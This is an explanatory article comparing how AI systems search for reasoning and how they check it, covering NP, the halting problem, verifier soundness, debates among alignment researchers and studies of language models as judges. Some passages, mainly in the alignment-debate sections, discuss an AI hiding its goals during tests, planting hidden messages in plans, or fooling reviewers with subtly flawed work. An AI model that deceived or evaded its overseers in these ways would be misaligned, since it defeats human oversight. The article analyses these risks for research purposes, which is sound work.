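# Verifiers that check supplied reasoning and generators that search for it in AI systems

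## What separates checking reasoning from searching for it?

An AI system can reach a trustworthy conclusion either by searching for the reasoning itself or by checking reasoning supplied by someone else. Computer scientists have studied the difference for more than fifty years, mostly by comparing how long each takes. The difference now matters in practice because AI systems write proofs and programs much faster than people can read them.

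In a standard Sudoku, for example, the solver fills a grid of 81 cells so that each digit from 1 to 9 appears exactly once in every row, column and 3-by-3 box. If 30 cells are given, each of the 51 blanks can hold any of nine digits, so a blind search has $9^{51}$ possible fillings, or about $4.6 \times 10^{48}$. A computer that tried a billion billion fillings a second would need more than $10^{23}$ years to try them all. Checking a completed grid is much quicker, because it only requires comparing the grid with the 30 given digits and checking 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 boxes for repeated digits.

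A backtracking program solves a Sudoku by filling one cell at a time and going back as soon as two equal digits clash. It finishes an ordinary puzzle in a fraction of a second because it skips nearly all of the $9^{51}$ ways to fill 51 empty cells. On larger grids, the possibilities multiply so fast that even backtracking can become too slow to be practical. Checking a completed grid still takes little work, since even a 25-by-25 grid has only 75 rows, columns and boxes to check.

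### Generators, verifiers and their errors

A *generator* produces candidate answers, arguments or proofs, usually by search or sampling. A *verifier* accepts or rejects a candidate it is given. A *prover* is a generator whose output is an argument meant to convince a verifier. A *certificate* is extra data that makes a claim quick to check. For the claim "this puzzle has a solution", the completed grid is the certificate.

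*Self-Proving Models* (Paradise, 2026), a set of slides for an MIT course, gives the standard definitions of the two properties a good verifier needs. *Completeness* means that for every correct claim, there is an honest prover who can get the verifier to accept it. *Soundness* means that no prover, however dishonest, can get an incorrect claim accepted with a probability above some small number δ, the soundness error. Neither property is enough alone, because a verifier could be perfectly sound by rejecting everything or perfectly complete by accepting everything. The Sudoku check is complete and has a soundness error of zero.

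Many verifiers, including people and AI models that grade answers, come with no such guarantee. Researchers describe these verifiers with two measured rates. The *true-positive rate* is the share of right candidates that the verifier accepts, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. The share of accepted candidates that are right also depends on how many were right to begin with. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 candidates, of which 10 are right, and the verifier has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The verifier accepts 9 right candidates and about 50 wrong ones, so fewer than one in six of the accepted candidates is right.

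A low false-positive rate is also weaker than soundness. The rate is an average over the wrong candidates the researchers collected, whereas soundness covers every wrong claim and every possible prover. A judge might accept only 2% of the wrong answers in a test set and still be fooled every time by a prover who uses one particular misleading argument.

### Short certificates and the class NP

Sudoku belongs to a large family of problems with the same lopsided shape. Take any question with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a certain puzzle has a solution. The class NP consists of the questions for which every yes has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, the official description of the problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute, makes "short" and "quickly" exact. Write $L$ for the set of inputs whose answer is yes. Then $L$ is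 in NP if there are a fixed number $k$ and a checking relation $R$ such that, for every input $w$,

$$w \in L \iff \text{there is a } y \text{ with } |y| \le |w|^k \text{ and } R(w, y).$$

Here $y$ is the certificate and the bars stand for length. A computer must be able to evaluate $R$ in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The N in NP stands for "nondeterministic". In its award profile of Cook, the BBVA Foundation explains this as first guessing a candidate, then checking efficiently that it is a solution.

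One of Cook's examples is the composite numbers, which have a divisor other than 1 and themselves. The number 83 is a certificate that 8,051 is composite, because anyone can check it by dividing. Mathematicians have since found a polynomial-time method for deciding whether a number is composite, but the method does not produce a divisor. Finding one is the factoring problem, which Cook considers unlikely to have a polynomial-time solution, so we can know that a certificate exists without having a practical way to find it.

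The definition guarantees short certificates only for questions whose answer is yes. A completed grid shows that a puzzle has a solution, but there may be no comparably short proof that a puzzle is unsolvable. Cook reports that researchers expect no such proofs to exist in general for the hardest problems in NP. If a verifier has received only bad certificates, that is therefore weak evidence that the claim is false, since a valid certificate may exist that has not been supplied.

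P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time without a certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. No one has proved whether the two classes are the same. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported in late November that most computer scientists believe they differ.

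If P and NP were equal, finding certificates would also take only polynomial time. Cook's argument for this uses logical formulas, but it carries over to Sudoku. Suppose a program could quickly answer whether a partly filled grid has a completion. The solver writes a 1 in the first blank and asks the program. If the answer is no, the solver tries a 2, and so on until the answer is yes, then moves to the next blank. Each blank takes at most eight questions, so 408 questions are enough to fill all 51. A computer can also check a formal proof in polynomial time, so if P and NP were equal, it could find a proof in polynomial time for any theorem that has one of reasonable length.

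In the past few months, it has become less clear how much harder search is than checking in the worst case. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula built from clauses of three terms. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the time needed to solve it grows exponentially with the number of variables, $n$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis in October with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$. OpenAI announced its own refutation the same week. Neither result shows that P equals NP, and OpenAI's algorithm gives no practical help with search. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even its best version amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer's memory could hold.

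### Checking ends, searching may not

So far the difference has been one of time. For proofs there is a further difference, which is whether the job ends at all.

A *formal proof* is a finite list of statements in a fixed symbolic language, where each statement is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by one of a fixed set of rules. To check a proof, a program compares each statement with the axioms and rules. The list is finite and each comparison is mechanical, so the program always reaches an answer, even if the list isn't a valid proof.

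If the program is given only the claim, it can go through all strings of symbols in order of length, run the checker on each, and stop at the first one that proves the claim. It will eventually find a proof if one exists, but otherwise it will run forever. However long it has run without success, we can't tell from that alone whether a proof exists.

The obvious repair is a cutoff: compute from the claim some length that its shortest proof cannot exceed, and give up there. For the standard logic of mathematics, the predicate calculus, no program can compute such a length. If one could, searching up to the cutoff would settle for every claim whether it has a proof, and Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that. (Cook, in an interview, The Varsity's *Is it easier to check if a problem’s solution is true* (2010), names this as one of two cases in which Turing proved that an algorithm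 cannot exist.)

The other case is the halting problem, the question of whether a program will ever stop. If a program stops, the number of steps it takes is a certificate, because a checker can run the program for that many steps and see that it has stopped. If the program never stops, no such number exists, and there is no general method for discovering that. Cook draws the parallel with NP directly. Both kinds of problem have a checking relation, but a certificate in NP has to be short, while one for halting can have any length. The length limit makes a blind search in NP finite, though still hopeless. The Sudoku search, for example, stops after $9^{51}$ attempts.

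In the proof assistant Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every proof. Freer and Subramanian (2026) note in *Lean* that being able to state a claim in Lean does not guarantee that any automated search will find a proof of it, even if one exists.

### Who chooses the candidates

A program that searches for a proof by going through all strings runs a proof checker on each one. A backtracking Sudoku solver likewise tests for clashes after every digit. So a proof searcher is a verifier plus a part that supplies candidates. The two designs differ in whether the system itself or someone outside it chooses which candidates to check. AI systems arrange this choice in three ways.

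In the simplest arrangement, a generator works alone. A *language model* is a program that computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The user asks it a question and accepts the answer without checking it, trusting the model because of its past accuracy. Paradise points out that an accuracy of 99% is an average over typical inputs, so the user still can't tell whether this particular answer is among the 1% that are wrong.

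A verifier can also check candidates from outside. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture that bears on the prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean code, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). Hardly anyone will read that much code, but other people can run Lean's kernel over it without knowing how the models found the argument.

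In the last arrangement, a generator proposes answers and a verifier filters them in a loop. The simplest version is *best-of-N sampling*, which draws N answers from a model and keeps the one the verifier rates highest. *Reinforcement learning*, which trains a model to make rewarded outputs more likely, can use the verifier's approval as the reward. In the form that Paradise describes, the model writes a batch of answers with supporting arguments, the training program discards those the verifier rejects and adjusts the model towards the rest, and the cycle repeats.

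If the verifier in such a loop is sound, its acceptance rate gives a lower bound on how often the model is right. Suppose the verifier accepts the trained model's answers on all but a fraction ε of inputs, and its soundness error is δ. It then accepts wrong answers on at most δ of inputs, so the model is right on at least 1 − ε − δ of them. If ε is 5% and δ is 1%, the model is right on at least 94% of inputs.

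This bound does not guarantee that the loop will produce the desired answer. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, describes a website where AI agents have been working publicly on P versus NP since 22 November, and where a claim counts only once Lean has accepted it. After about twenty hours, the site showed 5,369 agent sessions, 457 checked lemmas (smaller results on the way to a theorem) and five refuted claims. Maier judged that none of this had brought an answer any closer.

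Who chooses the candidates doesn't matter if the verifier makes no mistakes and any answer it accepts will do. For example, a grid that passes the full Sudoku check is a solution, whoever filled it in. The choice matters when the verifier makes mistakes or when only some of the answers it accepts will do, which are also the two ways a verifier can fail its user.

The first way a verifier can fail is by accepting something false. An outsider who wants a false claim to pass can look for the verifier's mistakes and exploit them. A loop of generating and checking can also accept a false claim without anyone intending it, if it runs enough times. If a verifier with a 5% false-positive rate checks 100 wrong candidates, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is above 99%.

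The second failure is to accept something true that is not what the user needed. In the Sudoku example, if the programmer who wrote the check remembered the 27 groups but forgot the comparison with the 30 given digits, about $6.7 \times 10^{21}$ completed grids would pass. All of them are correct Sudokus, and a prover can submit whichever is easiest to produce, but only one solves the user's puzzle. Freer and Subramanian call the corresponding danger in formal mathematics "specification risk". The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement is the one its author meant. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, had the same concern about the AI-written proofs that OpenAI released in the autumn. He worried less about bugs in Lean than about people or models coding a theorem into it wrongly, so that Lean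 verifies a different theorem. Even when the statement is the intended one, it can do harm if someone else selects a proof about an agent's own options and the agent acts on it.

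## Is checking always easier than finding?

In many everyday tasks, as in Sudoku, checking an answer takes far less work than finding one. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei thinks this difference largely decides which tasks AI will master. One of his examples is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, but any layperson can quickly see whether it works. Another is BrowseComp, a test in which an AI system answers questions by searching the web. Finding an answer can mean visiting hundreds of websites, but checking a proposed answer is often quick because the checker knows what to search for.

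Wei doesn't claim that checking is always easier than finding. The obvious way to check the sum of two 900-digit numbers is to add them again. A shortcut couldn't save much work, because adding the numbers takes hardly more work than reading them. Wei also mentions data-processing programs, where following someone else's code can take as long as writing your own.

People who disagree about whether checking is easier than finding often mean different things by "finding", which can be producing any candidate or producing a right one. Some claims take much longer to check than to make. Anyone can propose a diet of nothing but bison and broccoli, but it would take years to learn whether the diet is healthy. Finding a diet and knowing that it is healthy would take the same years of trials.

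People can also make checking easier by preparing in advance. With an answer key, anyone can quickly mark a competition maths problem, and a good set of test cases makes checking a program almost as easy. Somebody still has to write the key or the tests, so the effort is worthwhile mainly when there are many candidates to check, as there usually are in AI training.

### Wei's "verifier's law"

Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that help:

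- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes only seconds.
- The verifier can check many solutions at the same time.
- The verifier's rating closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- The rating is a graded score, so developers can rank solutions and not just pass or fail them.

He reasons that reinforcement learning improves a model by rating its attempts. A fast and accurate verifier lets the model make many attempts and learn a lot from each.

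Google's AlphaEvolve, which Wei describes as a clever form of guess-and-check, has worked on problems with all five properties. One problem is to fit 11 hexagons with sides of length 1 into the smallest possible outer hexagon. A candidate solution gives the position and angle of each of the 11 hexagons. A computer can quickly check that they all lie inside the outer hexagon and that none of the 55 pairs overlap. The size of the outer hexagon is the score.

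Wei predicted that AI would solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years. The Lean proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 fits his broader view, although Lean only passes or fails a proof. His evidence from benchmarks is weaker. He says that virtually all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and that AI has solved most of them. But he says a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular, so popular benchmarks include few hard-to-check tasks to compare with the easy-to-check ones.

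### A program that halts

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks a similar selection effect explains why people believe checking is easier in general. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), he points out that NP contains, by definition, only problems whose solutions are easy to check. If P and NP differ, some of those problems are much harder to solve than to check, but this doesn't show that checking is easier for problems outside NP.

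His counterexample comes from the halting problem. Writing a program that halts is trivial, since a single line that prints "hello" will do, but checking whether a given program halts can be very hard. For example, a short program could try all positive whole numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$, with $n$ greater than 2, and stop if it finds $a^n + b^n = c^n$. It never halts, but knowing that requires Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove.

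Turing showed that no single method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts. If a program H could always do this, we could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own text as input. If H outputs "yes", D loops forever, and if H outputs "no", D halts. When D runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H's output indicates, so H is wrong in either case and can't exist.

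Several commenters replied that Wentworth had given the verifier a much bigger job than the generator, because the verifier must handle every possible program while the generator picks only one. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, compared this to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. He could easily make a twelve-inch pile, but would need very precise instruments to tell whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches was tall enough. In practice he would ask for a taller pile. Likewise, if he asked for a program that halts and couldn't tell whether the one he received did, he would send it back.

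A verifier that rejects any reasoning it can't check is incomplete but can still be sound. To ensure that programs halt, one commenter suggested accepting only those without loops or recursive calls (steps in which a program runs itself again). Every program that passes will halt, and the rule is easy to apply, but it rejects most useful software. A less strict verifier could allow loops if the generator also supplies a proof that they end.

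In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato compared finding true statements about a program, such as "this variable is never negative", with checking statements that someone else supplies. They proved a precise version of the common belief that finding is harder. They also proved a version of Rice's theorem for both tasks. The usual theorem rules out any general method for deciding non-trivial questions about what programs do. Checking can therefore be easier than finding even though no method can do it perfectly for all programs.

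Wentworth answered Christiano that sending work back only helps if the verifier notices a problem. An adversary would look for a flawed program that seems obviously fine. Christiano expected that someone else could then point out the trick. He had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, where programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and judged that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly easily once they knew where to look. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice tricks too subtle to recognise, so not having seen any is weak evidence that none exist. The contest partly avoids this problem because entrants reveal their own tricks, but it only tests what human programmers can hide, and a stronger AI might hide things better.

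### Claims that nothing is wrong

Pointing out a trick in a program shows that a flaw exists. It is much harder to show that there are no flaws. Let $R(w, y)$ mean that the program $w$ misbehaves on the input $y$. The two claims are then

$$\text{"}w\text{ has a flaw"}: \ \exists y \, R(w, y) \qquad\qquad \text{"}w\text{ has no flaw"}: \ \forall y \, \neg R(w, y).$$

The symbol $\exists$ means "there is", $\forall$ means "for every" and $\neg$ means "not". A single bad input is a certificate for the claim on the left, but establishing the claim on the right by testing would mean trying every input. If the program takes two 64-bit numbers, there are $2^{128}$ possible inputs, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. A computer that tried a billion billion of them a second would need about ten trillion years. The class co-NP consists of yes-or-no questions, like "is this program free of flaws?", where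 every *no* has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly.

Some claims of absence are still easy to check. For example, the polynomial-time test for composite numbers can confirm that a number has no divisors other than 1 and itself. Often, though, nobody knows a shortcut. In the hexagon problem, a computer can quickly confirm that a particular arrangement fits, but to confirm that the outer hexagon is the *smallest* possible, it would have to rule out every tighter arrangement. AlphaEvolve can therefore find a better packing without showing that it is the best.

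Many safety claims are claims that something is absent. A layperson can see that a photo uploads to the Instagram-like site, but can't see for themselves that strangers are unable to read private messages. A commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gave the example of an AI-written plan that might contain a dangerous hidden message. Even if the plan contains no such message, that is hard to confirm by reading it. The same commenter thought it could be even harder to tell whether a series of actions is the first half of a strategy for taking over the world. As in chess, the answer depends on how everyone else might respond and what the planner could do next.

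One response is to have AI systems look for flaws, fix what they find and repeat until they find nothing more. How reassuring that is depends on where any remaining flaws come from. Suppose a program has a 50% chance of containing a flaw, and each review has an 80% chance of finding a flaw that is there. If the reviews are independent and never raise false alarms, three reviews that find nothing reduce the chance of a flaw to about 0.8%. But if any flaw would have been planted by an adversary who chose a kind this reviewer always misses, the chance stays at 50% however many reviews find nothing.

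### Can people check an AI's alignment research?

*Alignment* is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Some researchers hope to hand much of this work to AI. People, or AI systems they trust, would then have to judge the AI's proposals, some of which might come from misaligned systems.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that people could check the plans of an AI smarter than us. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that such an AI will consider options we would never think of, and that its actions will have effects in a world we only partly understand. If we could foresee every effect of its plans, he says, it would have to be weaker than people in that domain. He compares us to someone in the thirteenth century who could study the whole design of an air conditioner and still not understand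 why the air comes out cold, because they don't know the physics. He also thinks the field of AI safety can't tell real progress from noise.

Christiano responded two weeks later in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He called the claim that people couldn't verify such work "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". It didn't match his experience of research and development, where "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

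Yudkowsky is right that people may be unable to understand a stronger AI's work, but checking doesn't always require understanding. Someone in the thirteenth century could check that an air conditioner works by switching it on and feeling the cold air. Mathematicians can rely on Lean's kernel to check a proof they haven't read. Yudkowsky's case is stronger where there is no proof checker and a trial run doesn't help. He expects the first serious failure of a powerful enough AI to be fatal, and a system hiding its goals could behave in tests exactly as an aligned one would.

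Christiano's appeal to experience has a different weakness, because most researchers want their work to succeed and later experiments expose many of their mistakes. Wentworth adds that people tend to outsource tasks whose results are easy to check, so everyday experience of delegation is a biased sample. Christiano is also less confident about alignment than about research in general. In the comments on *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), a post by Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, Christiano placed alignment somewhere between mathematics and fields that rest on complicated judgements.

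In the same discussion, Wentworth argued that of all the possible ten-page documents that would look to a reviewer like good alignment proposals, only a small fraction would be good. Another commenter illustrated this with made-up numbers. If $2^{200}$ proposals looked promising and $2^{100}$ of them were correct, someone who picked a promising-looking one at random would have about one chance in $10^{30}$ of getting a correct one.

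Christiano objected that the same argument would apply to proposals written by people, and that its conclusion doesn't depend on how smart the author is. I think this objection is decisive against an argument from counting alone, since no generator picks at random.

Researchers who are trying to be right reach correct ideas far more often than one would expect from the count. The count still shows a danger in training an AI on approval alone. A reviewer's approval can steer the AI towards the $2^{200}$ proposals that look promising, but not towards the correct ones among them.

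Leike pointed out that reviewers don't need to recognise every good proposal if they never accept a bad one, because an AI can keep producing more. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is good and the reviewer recognises only a tenth of the good ones. If the reviewer never accepts a bad proposal, they will accept one good proposal in every 10,000 they review, on average. If they accept 1% of the bad ones, they will also accept about 100 bad proposals. Leike doubted that people could be accurate enough unaided, and was more hopeful about giving them AI assistance. Whether that assistance is enough depends on how well language models check work, and on whether a weak verifier can learn enough by questioning a stronger prover.

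Much of the dispute is about how good the checking has to be. Christiano claims that judging research is easier than doing it, and ordinary research gives this a good deal of support. Yudkowsky asks whether the judging would be good enough to prevent a catastrophe, and ordinary research provides much less evidence about that. When Wentworth said that peer review is easier than writing papers only because reviewers are allowed to miss problems, Christiano answered that delegation only needs a meaningful chance of catching fraud. That standard is reasonable when people can recover from the frauds they miss, but it isn't enough if accepting one bad proposal could be fatal.

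Whether checking is easier than finding may also depend on the kind of alignment research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Joe Carlsmith is most optimistic about work that people can evaluate through experiments and formal methods. He suggests using AI to do a lot of that work first, then using the results to help automate conceptual research, which is harder to evaluate.

### When checking is easier

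Checking is easier than finding only if the verifier knows what counts as a right answer. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth gives the example of choosing the fridge that best serves his long-term values. He can't write down a test for that, and even a mathematical proof that one fridge was best wouldn't help, because he couldn't tell whether its assumptions about his values were correct. A commenter replied that a purchase only has to make the buyer's life better, even if a longer search would have found a better option. This standard is much easier to check, and it is usually enough for a fridge.

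The verifier also needs evidence about the particular piece of work. Wentworth imagines a product made by 100 workers that fails if any one of them makes a mistake. Everyone can see when the product fails, but a worker who built one small part can't tell whether that part caused the failure. Finding out could be a large and expensive project of its own.

The generator can often make the verifier's job easy by supplying a certificate with its answer. Multiplying two large primes is quick, but someone who sees only the product may have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the generator also supplies the primes, the verifier only has to test that both are prime and multiply them. A verifier can reject every answer that lacks a certificate, provided that some useful answers come with one it can check.

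## Do language models check better than they solve?

Language models can often improve their answers to maths problems by scoring several of their own attempts and discarding those with low scores. Yet models are sometimes less accurate at judging answers than at answering the same questions. Both findings can hold for the same model and questions, because a filter can be useful even if it makes more mistakes than the generator.

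### The generation-verification gap

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang et al., 2025) defines the *generation-verification gap* as the rise in expected quality from using a verifier's scores to filter or reweight a generator's answers. Suppose $u(x,y)$ is the true quality of answer $y$ to question $x$, such as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected quality of a generator $f$, written $J(f)$, is the average of $u$ over the questions and the answers $f$ gives.

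A verifier $g$ gives each answer a score $\hat u_g(x,y)$, and a function $w$ turns the score into a weight. In the simplest case, the weight is 1 if the score passes some threshold and 0 if it doesn't. The reweighted generator, $f_g$, gives each answer with a probability proportional to its old probability times its weight. The gap is the difference in quality:

$$f_g(y \mid x) \propto f(y \mid x)\, w(\hat u_g(x, y)), \qquad \text{gap}(f, g) = J(f_g) - J(f).$$

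If $f$ and $g$ are the same model, the gap measures how much the model gains from its own judgement.

In one example, a babysitter is paid 12 dollars an hour, and the problem is to find how much she earns in 50 minutes. The generator gives five answers, and three are right (10 dollars), so its accuracy is 60%. The verifier accepts two of the right answers and one of the wrong ones. The accepted answers are therefore 66.7% accurate, which is 6.7 percentage points higher than the generator's accuracy.

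Song and colleagues measured the gap on two sets of maths problems, drawing 128 answers to each question. They used base models, which have had only their initial training on large amounts of text (*pretraining*). The smallest models gained nothing from checking their own answers. Among the larger ones, the gap showed no clear trend as pretraining computation increased. A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, so stronger models have less room to improve.

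Song and colleagues therefore also calculated a *relative gap*, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible. In the babysitting example, this is 6.7 points out of a possible 40, or about 17%. When the verifier reasoned in writing before giving a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap rose steadily with pretraining compute. They conjecture that it rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount to the gap.

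The gains didn't last when models trained repeatedly on their own filtered answers. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of model size. The answers also became less varied, possibly because the models failed to recognise correct answers they rarely gave.

### How a poor judge can be a useful filter

A positive gap is a fairly low bar. Suppose a share $p$ of the answers to a question is right, and the verifier has a true-positive rate $t$ and a false-positive rate $r$. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

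$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)r},$$

which is greater than $p$ whenever $t$ is greater than $r$. The verifier only has to accept right answers more often than wrong ones.

For example, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. As a verifier, it accepts 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, or 72 right answers and 5 wrong ones. Filtering therefore raises the share of right answers from 90% to about 93.5%. But only 77 of the verifier's 100 verdicts are correct (72 acceptances and 5 rejections), so the model is much less accurate at checking than at solving.

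This is why a positive gap is compatible with the main finding of *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, that language models are often less accurate at verifying solutions than at solving the same tasks. The paper reports this for multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. The models were better at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting wrong ones, and they missed small errors in otherwise correct solutions. They did better when given explicit criteria.

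A verifier's accuracy also depends on the share of right answers in the test. Suppose a model accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 40% of wrong ones. Its verdicts are 67.5% accurate if half the answers are right, and 89.5% accurate if nine in ten are. If the same model solves 80% of the questions, it would look better at solving than checking in the first test, and better at checking in the second.

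Guessing also complicates the comparison. A verifier that flips a coin is right about half the time, while a generator that guesses a long number is almost never right. A model that scores 60% at checking and 50% at solving may therefore have learned very little about checking.

The most direct evidence that checking is easier comes from competition maths. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 80 recent problems. Most came from olympiads, and most called for a proof or other open-ended answer. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a total of 200 solutions. Mathematical experts spent more than 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps and judged 58% of them correct.

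Each of the three models also marked its own solutions. For every solution, the researchers compared the share of steps the model got right (the *solve rate*) with the share of its verdicts that agreed with the experts (the *verification rate*). The verification rate was higher for all but a few problems.

However, a verifier that marked every step as correct would have a verification rate equal to the solve rate. If six steps out of ten are right, it agrees with the experts on those six. The verification rate exceeds the solve rate whenever the verifier rejects more wrong steps than right ones. A higher verification rate therefore shows that the models could find some of their own mistakes, but it doesn't show that they could reliably tell a good proof from a bad one.

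The marking rules also widened the difference. The experts marked a step wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake. If a ten-step proof has an error at step four and every later step depends on it, the solve rate is 30%. A verifier that finds the error and applies the same rule will be right about all ten steps.

Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were right throughout. A verifier that rejected all 72 solutions would have been 94% accurate. When ranking verifiers on the full set, Pandit and colleagues therefore measured accuracy separately on right and wrong items and averaged the two, so a verifier that always gives the same verdict scores 50%. On individual steps, GPT-5 scored 87% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 71%. The weakest of the 29 verifiers they tested marked nearly every step as correct.

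### Better generators make errors that are harder to catch

A verifier's ability only partly determines how well it checks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models answer more than 4,400 questions in maths, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each model check answers from all 15. They balanced right and wrong answers where possible.

Verifiers accepted more right answers on easy questions than on hard ones, but didn't consistently catch more errors on them. They often worked out their own answer and compared it with the one they were checking. On hard questions, their own answer was more likely to be wrong, so they sometimes rejected right answers that didn't match it. In 39% of the wrongful rejections on hard questions, the verifier had made a mistake in its own solution.

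The generator's strength mainly affected how often verifiers caught errors. On maths questions, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak generator, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak generators often contradicted themselves or made other easily visible mistakes. Strong generators were more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently from there, producing a well-organised solution with a wrong answer.

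A better generator may therefore reduce undetected errors by less than its accuracy suggests. Suppose the weak generator is wrong on 50 questions out of 100 and the strong one on 20. At the rates above, the verifier would miss 16 of the weak generator's errors and about 17 of the strong one's.

Zhou and colleagues found that a stronger verifier helped most on questions of medium difficulty, where checking improved almost in step with the verifier's own ability to solve problems. On hard maths questions, checking accuracy levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for random guessing. When the generator was strong or the questions were very easy or very hard, GPT-4o helped little more than a 7-billion-parameter model, and neither helped much.

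Checking can still make a small generator nearly as accurate as a larger one. On one group of fairly easy maths problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap was 2.5 points.

### Shared blind spots

A model that misremembers a theorem may use it wrongly in a proof and then accept the same mistake when it checks the proof. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters by comparing three kinds of verifier: the model that wrote the answer, other models from the same family, and models from different families. Across 37 models and nine sets of questions, they measured how much more accurate the accepted answers were than the generator's answers overall.

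Models gained least from checking their own answers and most when a model from another family checked them. The more a verifier's solutions resembled the generator's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Training models to reason better made them more useful for checking models from other families, but reduced what they gained from checking themselves.

Song and colleagues found that models gain relatively more from self-checking as pretraining compute grows, so the two results seem to conflict. Lu and colleagues suggest that newer reasoning models already check their work while solving. They found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 and 73% of those from DeepSeek's models, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Counting phrases is a crude way to measure self-checking, but the explanation is plausible, because a model that has already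 fixed the errors it can recognise will gain little from checking again.

Song and colleagues' experiments also show that the benefit of filtering answers depends heavily on which model checks which. On school maths problems with the Qwen-2 family, accuracy rose by 21.6 points when the largest model filtered the smallest model's answers, but by only 2.3 points when it filtered its own. When the smallest model filtered the largest model's answers, accuracy fell by 3.1 points.

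The type of task also matters. Lu and colleagues found larger gains in maths, Sudoku and 3-SAT than in questions that depend on specialist knowledge. A verifier can check a Sudoku against the rules, but it usually has to know a fact to check it. Even an easy check only helps if the model carries it out correctly. Song and colleagues found that only the largest models gained from checking their own grids in 4-by-4 Sudokus. Filtering raised the largest Qwen-2 model's accuracy from about 9% to 26%, while the three smaller ones gained essentially nothing.

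### Recognising a fact before recalling it

A person who can't name a country's capital may still recognise it in a list. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tested whether language models show the same pattern. They made up 150 facts that no model could have seen, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight models on sentences stating them. During training, they tested whether each model could give the answer when asked, and whether it could accept the right answer and reject a wrong one.

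The models learned to verify the facts before they could recall them. At some points in training, a model verified facts much better than chance while recalling almost none. The difference usually disappeared with enough training, but it returned when the researchers trained the models on unrelated facts. Recall then collapsed, while verification declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

Verification was less reliable when facts changed. After the researchers trained the models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer when asked, but when checking answers, they still accepted the old one too. The new training sentences never stated that the old answer was now wrong, and news and reference works often leave this out as well.

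Davidson and colleagues found a similar difference in GPT-5.4 with real facts. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, the model was right about half the time. When given a score and asked whether it was correct, it accepted 80% of the right scores and rejected 88% of the wrong ones, for an average of 84%. The raw difference overstates the advantage of checking, because random guessing would average 50% on the checking task and close to zero on recall. But checking accuracy was still about two thirds of the way from guessing to perfect, compared with about half for recall.

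Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a score and Alice is right. If the model's verdicts on the two scores are independent, it accepts Alice's score and rejects Bob's 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88). It accepts only Bob's score 2.4% of the time, and otherwise accepts both or neither.

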